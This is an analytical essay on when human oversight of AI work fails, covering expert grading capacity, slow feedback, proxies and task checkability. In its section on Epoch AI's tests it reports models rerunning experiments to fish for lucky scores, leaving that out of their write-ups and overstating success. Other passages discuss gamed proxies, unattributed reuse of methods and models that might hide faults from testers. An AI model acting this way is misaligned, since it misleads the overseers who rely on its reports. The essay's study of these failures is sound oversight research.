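In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In the 2024 trial, physicians who had a language model's help spent an average of 519 seconds, or just under nine minutes, on each case. If each of those people received one answer and a doctor spent that long checking it, the checking would take nearly 5.8 million hours a day. Mathieu Boniol and colleagues (2022) counted about 12.7 million doctors in the world in 2020, so roughly one doctor in eighteen would have to spend eight hours a day checking answers.

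Many everyday questions would take less time than the cases in the trial, but no health system could spare even a fraction of that many doctors. At the trial's pace, the 262 physicians behind HealthBench could grade about 14,500 answers a day, so they would need seven and a half years, working every day, to grade one day's answers.

Measuring average quality takes much less grading. The same panel could grade 1,000 answers in each of HealthBench's 26 specialities in less than two days. If 5% of the answers in a speciality were bad, and the graders could recognise them, a sample of 1,000 would put the figure between about 3.6% and 6.4%. There are therefore enough doctors for developers to find out how often a model goes wrong on routine questions, but too few to catch most of the individual errors before they reach patients.

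Answers on rare subjects are harder to grade. If a subspecialty had 300 doctors worldwide and each could spare an hour a week for grading, they could grade about 2,000 answers a week at nine minutes each. If one health question in 10,000 belonged to their subject, people would ask 28,000 such questions a week, and the specialists could check about 7% of them. Hard answers would take longer, which would lower that share.

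### Specialists who only rule things out

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a remedy that requires less of each specialist. They observe that a cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it isn't a heart disease. Their method uses many such partial judgments to estimate how accurate an AI system is, even if nobody knows most of the answers.

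Take a question with *K* possible answers, each belonging to a different field. The researchers pick one field at random and ask its specialist whether the answer lies there. If the specialist says yes, they have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they have only ruled out one option, but that is still informative. A correct AI answer never matches an option that a specialist has correctly ruled out, while a wrong one matches it with a chance of 1 in *K* − 1. If the AI system's answers avoid the ruled-out option a share *q* of the time, its accuracy *A* is

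$$A=(K-1)q-(K-2)$$

For example, with four options and *q* = 0.95, the AI system is right 85% of the time.

The price is a larger number of judgments. To estimate accuracy as precisely as with *n* known answers, the researchers need

$$\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

ruled-out options. In the example, that is 3.4 times as many. With 16 fields and an AI system that is right only 20% of the time, it is 71 times as many. The cost falls as the system improves, which is unusual among oversight methods, but with 16 fields it never drops below 15 times.

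In a test on medical abstracts, Yin and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy at 68.8% from ruled-out options alone and at 70.4% from correct labels. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the two estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, with wide margins of error. An automated search for better AI agents also used these partial judgments to score its candidates, and the resulting agents did better than hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

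The researchers generated the judgments from known answers instead of asking real specialists, so the judgments were always correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, especially on unusual cases. If they failed to recognise 20% of the diseases in their own field, a perfect AI system would appear to be right only about 80% of the time, because the method would mark it wrong when it correctly identified a disease they had missed. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that biased answers and overlapping fields are problems, and that open-ended questions may not fit a list of options. The method also measures a system's average accuracy, so a doctor still would not know whether to trust an AI diagnosis for a particular patient.

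### Whether AI graders can replace the experts

Some people expect AI models to end the shortage of experts by doing the grading, and several of the studies above support this view. HealthBench uses a language model to apply the physicians' criteria, and the model agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. MAI-DxO's judge agreed with doctors on 107 of 112 diagnoses. An AI agent found most of the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

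In the first two cases, however, experts had already supplied the criteria or the correct diagnosis, and in the third the agent relied on published research. These AI graders save experts' time by applying knowledge that experts wrote down earlier. This is valuable because one set of criteria can be used to grade millions of answers. Written criteria can even help people grade work that is better than their own. HealthBench's physicians could improve on answers from the AI models of September 2024, but not on those from the models of April 2025, as judged by criteria that physicians had written.

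In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try to capture more of what experts know by interviewing senior practitioners about real AI answers and turning their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then label a set of answers by these standards, a senior expert settles their disagreements, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that builds these judges. They have tested the method on news reporting but not yet on medicine.

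The judge did well on narrow tasks, such as deciding whether a cited source was unreliable, where its agreement with experts reached a kappa of 0.79. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards reached only 0.03 and 0.30, which suggests that a capable model does not automatically grade as an expert would. The comparison was a little unfair, because the coding agents had never seen the experts' definition of a bad source. On the overall quality of an answer's sources, even the judge that used the experts' standards had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts. Goldfarb and colleagues also note that experts can agree and still be wrong, and that a different panel might have set different standards.

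A judge of this kind helps when experts are short of time, but not when they lack the skill to grade correctly. If every cardiologist holds the same mistaken belief, a judge that imitates cardiologists perfectly will repeat the mistake and mark down an AI system that corrects it. A judge that relies on its own knowledge could avoid this, and as models outperform doctors at diagnosis, it might well grade better than doctors do. But models tend to give their own work higher grades, and, as with AI code reviewers, the judge may share the blind spots of the system it grades.

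To show that an AI judge is better than the experts, people need cases where the correct answer can be confirmed by other means, such as a vitamin C level, a biopsy, or a laboratory test of whether a newly designed protein binds to its target. Medicine has many such cases. Hospitals could record the judge's verdicts before the results arrive, then compare their accuracy with that of specialists' verdicts. If the judge was more accurate, it would deserve more trust on similar cases, though not necessarily on treatments whose effects take twenty years to appear.

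## Slow feedback as a cause of early failure

If a treatment's effects take twenty years to appear, neither a specialist nor an AI judge can yet check today's advice against them. Such delays may explain the order in which oversight fails across domains. Grading would fail first where outcomes arrive late, rarely or never, even if AI is stronger in other domains. If so, the time people wait to learn whether they were right would predict the next failure better than AI's benchmark scores.

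Slow outcomes arrive too late for the decision at hand, and they also give graders fewer chances to learn what good work looks like. Suppose an expert makes 50 judgments a year for 30 years. The expert sees nearly all 1,500 outcomes if each takes a week, but only 500 if each takes 20 years, and those all arrive in the last ten years of the career.

### When to trust expert judgment

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from opposing traditions, tried to determine when professional intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually came up with one workable plan and needed no other. He also admired research on nurses who recognised dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell how each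 would do, but the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, with cues that reliably indicate what will happen. People must also be able to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions, because people can feel just as sure when neither is present.

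*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992), a review that Kahneman and Klein drew on, compared the performance of experienced people across occupations. They did well in livestock judging, astronomy, chess, accounting and grain inspection, among other fields, but poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor, for instance, may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman noted that intelligence analysts and finance professionals get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Such experts might assess an AI system's short-term advice accurately and its long-term advice poorly, yet feel just as sure of both assessments.

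This comparison does not isolate the effect of delay, because the two groups of occupations also differ in how predictable their subjects are. Stockbrokers see prices change within seconds and still do poorly, because a share's price already reflects most of what the public knows. Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he was infecting them himself.

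Political forecasting combines slow feedback with an unpredictable subject. In a project that ran for almost 20 years, according to Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock asked experts to predict political and economic events. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and they blame the complexity of history more than the experts. Collins is kinder to the experts, saying that they did badly but other people did worse, and that simple algorithms beat the experts. In *Long range subjective probability*, a draft of a later study, Tetlock and his co-authors complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. The original questions were mostly about events one, three or five years ahead.

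The later study, published as *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), scored forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 and nobody could fully score until 2022. It found that accuracy fell faster on topics where experts had no advantage at shorter range. Short-range results may therefore give some indication of which long-range judgments to trust.

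If an outcome is truly unpredictable, AI cannot predict it either, so graders have no better forecast to overlook. Slow feedback is a greater threat to oversight when outcomes are somewhat predictable but people have had little chance to learn the signs. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with those of algorithms. The algorithms did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. Algorithms are good at finding weak cues and using them consistently. AI systems could therefore learn to give better long-term advice than people do, while people still could not tell the systems' good advice from their bad advice.

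### Hurricanes and proteins

AI is very strong at forecasting hurricanes, and outcomes arrive quickly. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, in the season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. It only matched them on storm strength.

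The National Hurricane Center scores a path forecast by the distance between the storm's predicted position and its actual position at that time, which analysts work out after the storm. Final scores take months. The Center's *Forecast Verification Report* for the 2025 season (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) is dated 30 March. Preliminary scores come much sooner. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) compared the models within a week of Hurricane Isaias striking Florida in October 2026. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while two sets of traditional physics-based forecasts had predicted landfall at least a day too late.

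Forecasters can use these scores without understanding how the model works. The model uses weather data about 100 times coarser than traditional models do, and Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls its accuracy at that resolution "an open research question". Quick outcomes also expose bad AI work. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm paths well, but in 2025 it predicted storm strength less accurately than assuming typical values for the time and place would have. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the previous year's storms.

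Average error still leaves out some of what people want from a forecast. DeepMind's model had the smallest path errors for Hurricane Lowell, but its early forecasts changed far more from one to the next than the official ones did. The Center knowingly gives up a little accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials use them to decide on evacuations. So although forecasts are scored against what the storm does, people still have to choose what to score.

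Protein design shows that quick outcomes also help where a general-purpose AI system is not the best tool available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes laboratory tests of small proteins that GPT-6.2 designed to bind to five human proteins. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that 35 of 322 designs, or 10.9%, showed evidence of binding. The Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (凤凰网, 2026) compares this with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. When GPT-6.2 redesigned parts of existing antibodies and similar molecules, 66% to 70% of the new versions bound.

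Nobody had to judge by eye which 35 designs would work. The quicker checks were poor at predicting this. Specialised models had supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the most promising designs for testing, yet about nine in ten of those failed to bind. In earlier work on proteins, *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, OpenAI similarly warned that tests run only on a computer are "often of limited value".

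Binding is only an early sign of success. Faisal points out that it is a long way from a working drug, and doctors may need years to learn whether a drug helps patients. A project can therefore get quick, clear feedback at first but slow feedback on the most important question.

### Strategy, policy and long-term treatment

The results of business strategy take longer to appear, and luck makes them harder to interpret. Kahneman and Klein suspect that many leaders celebrated for bold decisions owed their success more to luck than to genius. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%. Someone would need about 390 outcomes from each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that made four major decisions a year would need nearly a century to collect that many from one adviser.

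In public policy, a government usually cannot see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. A policy can also distort its own feedback, as the typhoid doctor did. If an AI system predicts that one district will have more crime than others and the police send more patrols there, officers may record more crime because more of them are looking. The prediction would then seem correct even if it was wrong.

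| Domain | AI's strength | When the outcome arrives | What a grader has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane paths | Better than official forecasts | Within days | The storm's actual path |
| Protein binding | Useful, but below RFdiffusion's reported success rate | After a laboratory test | A measurement of binding |
| Long-term treatment | Better than generalists at diagnosis, unclear for distant effects | Years or decades | Early signs and trials of older treatments |
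| Business strategy | Impressive plans, few tested results | Months or years, mixed with luck | Arguments, early sales and past cases |
| Public policy | No agreed measure | Years, often with no good comparison | Arguments, early statistics and other countries' experience |

If AI strength determined the order in which oversight fails, people would lose the ability to grade hurricane forecasts before they lost it in policy. The reverse seems more plausible, and it is what we would expect if feedback delay determined the order. But nobody has measured how informative graders' judgments of AI work are across all these domains, so the table does not prove that delay is the cause.

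Software doesn't fit a simple rule about delay, because automated tests run in minutes but reviewers are already short of time. Quick outcomes also reveal a weakness only if the relevant case comes up, and KataGo's weakness stayed hidden for a long time.

### Outcomes that nobody can safely wait for

For some tasks, waiting for the outcome is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a patient a new drug tests it directly but could kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but success there may not carry over to people.

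A developer who wants an AI system to make money can move gradually from safe tests to direct ones, for example from a pretend trading account to a real one and then to the valuation of a whole company. Real losses can be serious, but the developer can usually survive some of them and try again. Alignment research may have no such path, because nobody can release a misaligned system far more capable than people and then correct it after the catastrophe. Human judgments of the research would be a safer source of feedback, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that these judgments are systematically flawed on the fuzziest alignment tasks.

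A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by revenue and can usually recover from failed attempts, but that they have no equally objective measure of alignment, where one failure might be final. If this is right, AI could speed up research into more capable systems while people were already unable to grade its alignment research.

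Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He thinks people can evaluate some alignment research through experiments and formal methods, and could use large amounts of that research to help automate the more conceptual work safely. In one example of alignment research with quick feedback, Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods against ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' methods improved safety scores without reducing the model's capabilities, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit that used longer conversations.

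These results show that some alignment research can be checked safely, but not whether methods that work on today's models will work on systems that can deceive their testers. One reader of the note on automating alignment is reassured by how continuous AI progress has been, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, each model will provide evidence about a slightly more capable successor. That evidence would be much less useful if ability jumped suddenly or if a model learned to hide a fault that earlier models had shown openly.

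### When a quick measure becomes the target

People who cannot wait for an outcome often use a proxy, a quicker measure that usually rises and falls with the outcome. A drug company tests whether a protein binds, and investors look at quarterly profits. If good proxies exist, slow outcomes don't have to cause oversight to fail early.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano explains why proxies could become less reliable as AI improves. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Christiano expects AI to make trial and error far more powerful, and therefore to serve easily measured goals better than people's real goals.

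*What failure looks like* gives law enforcement as one example. A police force can treat fewer complaints and a stronger public sense of security as signs that it is doing well. With enough optimisation, it may do better on these measures by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and creating a false sense of security. *What failure looks like* predicts that people will notice such problems and refine the measures for a while, until the whole system becomes too complex for them to correct. Everyone may never agree that something has gone wrong, since many of the measures would still show improvement.

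Choosing from more plans can make a proxy fail. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is worthless but gets a higher proxy score than any good plan. A manager who considers ten random plans and picks the one with the highest score will choose a worthless one about 1% of the time. An AI system that considers 1,000 plans will do so 63% of the time, and one that considers 10,000 will do so almost every time. The proxy could therefore have worked well for the manager for decades and still fail soon after the AI system takes over.

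Christiano supports his argument about the future with examples from existing institutions, but it does not show how quickly proxies will fail. That speed depends partly on how often people can check proxies against real outcomes. Protein designers can compare their computer scores with laboratory results after each round and adjust the scores when they stop predicting binding. If a treatment's effects take twenty years to appear, a proxy could mislead doctors for most of that time before the evidence exposed it.

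### What AI changes in slow domains

People graded strategy, policy and long-range forecasts badly long before AI, so it may seem wrong to blame AI for failed oversight there. AI might even improve matters, since the algorithms in the review of 136 studies did about as well as people or better in 128 of them. An organisation could gain by replacing a poor human forecaster with a better automated one, even if nobody could grade the individual forecasts of either.

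This objection is partly right. In some slow domains, AI may make an existing weakness more important without causing a new one, and there may be no clear crossing date to observe. But old records are a worse guide to AI systems than to people. A hospital can still learn something about a surgeon from ten-year-old results, whereas developers replace AI models within months. The five-year results of a treatment Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended in June 2024 will not arrive until June 2029. By November 2026, the leading model scored 44 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's index. Evidence about slow outcomes will therefore usually describe an obsolete system, and faster progress makes that evidence out of date sooner.

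AI can also produce far more advice than people can. Thousands of organisations can follow the same model's advice before any of them sees the result, while a bad human strategist might harm a few companies in that time.

Another objection is that slow feedback should hold back AI as well as graders. Axios's *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that major AI gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. If AI improves slowly enough in such fields, it may take a long time to surpass even a weak grader.

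How much protection this gives depends on whether abilities transfer from domains with fast feedback to domains with slow feedback. GPT-6.2 designed its proteins with reasoning and general-purpose code, so some abilities clearly do transfer. Even a moderately capable AI system can escape oversight where graders are weak enough.

### Testing AI on past cases

People can use past records to backtest an AI system, which means asking it to predict outcomes they already know. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on records of nearly 5,000 storms and tested it on storms from 2023 and 2024. Forecasters then used it in live seasons. In principle, people could test political advice similarly by giving an AI system the information available in 1997 and asking it one of the questions Tetlock could not score until 2022.

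Kahneman and Klein's conditions for using an algorithm also suggest where backtesting will work: a reliable and measurable outcome, many similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make the results obsolete. Storms fit these conditions well. Medical records may fit them for common diseases with standard treatments, but corporate strategies and wars have few close precedents. Old predictions can also be too vague to score, even after the event, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes.

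Language models are also hard to test on forecasts of past events, because their training data covers those events. A model asked to predict the world of 2022 from the perspective of 1997 may reproduce what it learned about 2022 in training. Testers could use a model trained only on text from before 1997, but its results might not apply to current models, which learned from much more data.

A storm follows the same path whatever the forecast, but a company's future depends on which strategy it chooses. Historical records show only the results of strategies that companies tried. If an AI system recommends a new strategy, there is no past outcome to compare it with. People could test it in a trial, but they would have to wait for the result.

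## Task length and checkability instead of subject

A new strategy is hard to grade in any subject, whether it comes from a company or a research laboratory, but the laboratory also does work that anyone with an answer key could grade in seconds. If tasks differ more within a subject than between subjects, a single crossing date for "biology" would describe very little of what biologists do. Forecasting when oversight will fail for each type of task would make more sense.

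### Three tasks in one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to answer a multiple-choice question about enzymes, design a small protein that binds to a particular target, and write a five-year research plan.

An expert might need half an hour to answer the question, but a clerk with a correct key can mark the answer immediately. Designing the protein might take an expert months, but the laboratory can then test whether it binds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2's designs. The person reading the result doesn't need to know why one design is better than another. An expert could draft the research plan in two weeks, but nobody will know for five years whether its experiments worked, and even then nobody will know what a different plan would have discovered. Until then, reviewers have to judge whether the plan asks worthwhile questions, which is a fuzzy task.

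The plan therefore takes less work to produce than the protein but far longer to check. A task's length is separate from how easy it is to check, and neither follows from the task being biology. Grading the plan is more like grading a business strategy than grading the multiple-choice question.

Epoch AI already divides AI research into over sixty tasks in six categories, and rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI systems automate it. A second rating for how well people can grade AI work on each task would show where in the field oversight is weakest.

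### What time horizons measure

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no usable record. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. If a model has a 50% time horizon of *h*, its predicted chance of completing a task that takes people a time *t* is

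$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Success depends on the logarithm of *t*, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% time horizon is

$$h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR (2026) estimates *h* at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With β = 0.6, which roughly matches METR's results for that model, the predicted chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks. METR does find that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, so a long time horizon does not guarantee that a model will do short tasks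 correctly.

The values below come from Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), except those in the last row, which come from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a report on METR's November update.

| Period | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | About 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | About 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
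| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

According to Faisal, the length of task that leading models can complete now doubles every 3.6 months.

These numbers are less exact than they look. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven. By May 2026, METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates. Equal steps on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. If so, the jump from GPT-4 to o1 took less new ability than the chart suggests, while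 the ninefold increase from o1 to GPT-5.2 took more.

For oversight, the choice of tasks matters more than these details. METR designed its earlier tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified so that a program could score them. A critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, objected that only 14 tasks covered the range of lengths that then determined the leading models' scores. Most of those were cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies already train on. METR's chart therefore shows how well AI handles longer tasks when the results are easy to check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their scores drop substantially when people grade the work as a whole.

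Subject also affects the time horizon, as the 40- to 100-fold gap between software and computer use shows. But computer use is a way of doing tasks in many subjects, from booking travel to running laboratory equipment, so this comparison is partly between types of task.

### How long a task can people check?

A time horizon measures how long a task an AI system can do, but a crossing date also depends on how long a task people can check. Suppose checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work without AI, and a reviewer can spend four hours on each task. The reviewer can then check tasks of up to 40 hours, which is about GPT-6 Astra's time horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest tasks AI can do will take eight hours to check after one doubling and a full working week after a year. A tool that halved checking time would delay the crossing by only 3.6 months.

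This example assumes that checking time grows in proportion to task length. Few direct measurements exist, and there is reason to expect the relationship to differ between kinds of work.

Some results take the same time to check however long they took to produce. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. A timer can measure the improvement whether the work took eight hours or eighty, although someone still has to check that the program does the same job. Formal proofs are even easier to check, because a computer verifies every step.

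Checking time could also grow faster than task length. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. They could also check the answers in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. If every part of such a task can affect every other, ten parts have 45 pairs that might conflict, while twenty parts have 190. Doubling the length would then roughly quadruple the checking. Most systems have fewer connections, but a grader who samples a few parts could still miss an early decision that spoiled the later ones.

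People who test AI models already report that testing is becoming harder or more expensive. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a benchmark of digital work that becomes more expensive to score as models improve. The Center built an AI judge that opens the files in real applications, as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

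METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take professionals who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. Graders may know the project better, in which case they would usually do the task faster and could probably check it faster too.

### Why training favours checkable tasks

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easily AI can be trained to do a task is proportional to how easily people or programs can verify the result. Wei's criteria for verifiability include agreed standards, quick and reliable checks, and the ability to rank solutions. A system that gets a higher score for a slightly better solution can improve in small steps, whereas one that only learns whether it passed may get no useful signal until it succeeds. Karpathy similarly says that to practise a task, an AI system must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently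 and receive an automatic reward for each.

A weak grader makes training expensive as well as inaccurate. The measured difference between two versions of a model shrinks in proportion to grader informativeness, *s* − *f*, so the number of judgments needed to detect the difference grows roughly with

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}$$

A grader with an informativeness of 0.3 needs about 11 times as many judgments as a perfect one. If each judgment costs 100 times as much as an automatic test, the developer pays about 1,100 times as much for the same information. A developer with limited money will usually make more progress with another thousand coding problems than with another thousand research plans.

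Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports results that fit this account. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that METR rated the best model on the design task, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. Judgment is therefore improving too, but from a lower starting point.

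In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think changes in people and organisations will do more to determine the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it leads to superintelligence. If they are right about the chasm, AI will surpass people at open-ended work later than its benchmark scores suggest, giving graders of that work more time.

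In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with how well models did on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

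That may exaggerate the chasm, because employees can give a better model harder work. In a conversation published by Asterisk, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with the share of open software issues that AI solves. Once AI can handle one kind of issue, people use it to clear all issues of that kind, leaving only the ones it cannot solve. For the same reason, a company's internal success rate could stay flat while its models improved.

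Cotra also suggests that training on games, code and other simulated tasks may transfer to messier work. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress. Strong transfer would also make the verifier's law a less reliable guide to oversight, because a model could become good at writing research plans without anyone having graded many of them. People who had relied on AI being bad at such work would then have little time to get better at grading it.

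Human graders also measure the gap between AI performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's staff must be able to recognise a poor test to report that models design them. If they lost that ability, AI's measured performance on open-ended tasks could rise without any real improvement.

### Three tests within AI research

AI research is useful for comparing task types because one project can include routine programming, experiments with measurable results and decisions about which idea is worth pursuing.

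Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one that people recently devised. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen it. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

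The task looked easy to check because it had a numerical score, but both models reran almost identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look better. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true performance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear how little those methods did or how much they owed to earlier work. A reader could have confirmed every reported number and still wrongly believed that the research had succeeded. Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result closely to discover the failure.

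Newer models seem to have memorised SDPO from their training data but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. This suggests that models fall short partly because they have trouble carrying out ideas, not only because they lack original ones.

Fable 5 did much better with a fixed target. In METR's pilot, people using it needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People directed the work, so the results are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but the difference is in the direction Wei's law predicts.

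Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less clearly defined goal. The agents received the main research question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, argues that most evaluations had missed this weakness because they covered only narrow tasks with verifiable answers. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may prefer an approach that resembles their own, but these graders were unusually well qualified because they had worked on the same questions.

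Epoch AI's hand-graded office tasks also show how far benchmark scores can differ from performance on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, which included jobs such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In November, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models analysed a data centre to a contractor's standard. In research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

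The models also preferred their own output to better human work. On those comparisons, a model used as a grader would have negative informativeness, so training on its judgments would reward the worse work. Developers who use AI judges to train models on open-ended tasks could make the weakness harder to fix.

People could still recognise the failures in all three tests, but few organisations could grade everything so carefully. Epoch AI had a successful human method to compare against in one study, and in the other it graded work its own staff do regularly. Kirgis and colleagues used authors who had already studied the questions. An ordinary manager reading a confidently worded research report would have none of these advantages.

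### Where subject still matters

Two research plans from different subjects may be equally hard to check, but they need different graders. The GPQA results showed that expertise transfers poorly between sciences, so biologists cannot fill a shortage of chemistry graders.

The tools and records available for checking work also differ by subject. Mathematicians can use Lean's library, and meteorologists have decades of storm tracks. They can often use these to check work on a new type of task, while corporate strategists have nothing comparable for a similar task. Knowing only a task's subject therefore still helps in predicting how soon oversight might fail.

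Graders can lack time, evidence or skill, and task type and subject seem to affect different shortages. The time graders need depends mainly on how long and interconnected the work is, and the evidence they have depends on whether anyone can test the result. Whether they have enough skill depends mostly on the subject. Forecasts of when oversight will fail are probably best made for a type of task within a subject, because "biology" is too broad and "five-year plans" leaves out who will read the plans.

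If evidence is the main limit on oversight, failures could still spread across subjects by task type. People might lose the ability to grade AI's long-term plans in biology, business and public policy at around the same time, while they could still grade multiple-choice answers in all three. Forecasting each subject separately would miss this pattern, because the failure would affect many subjects but only some types of task.

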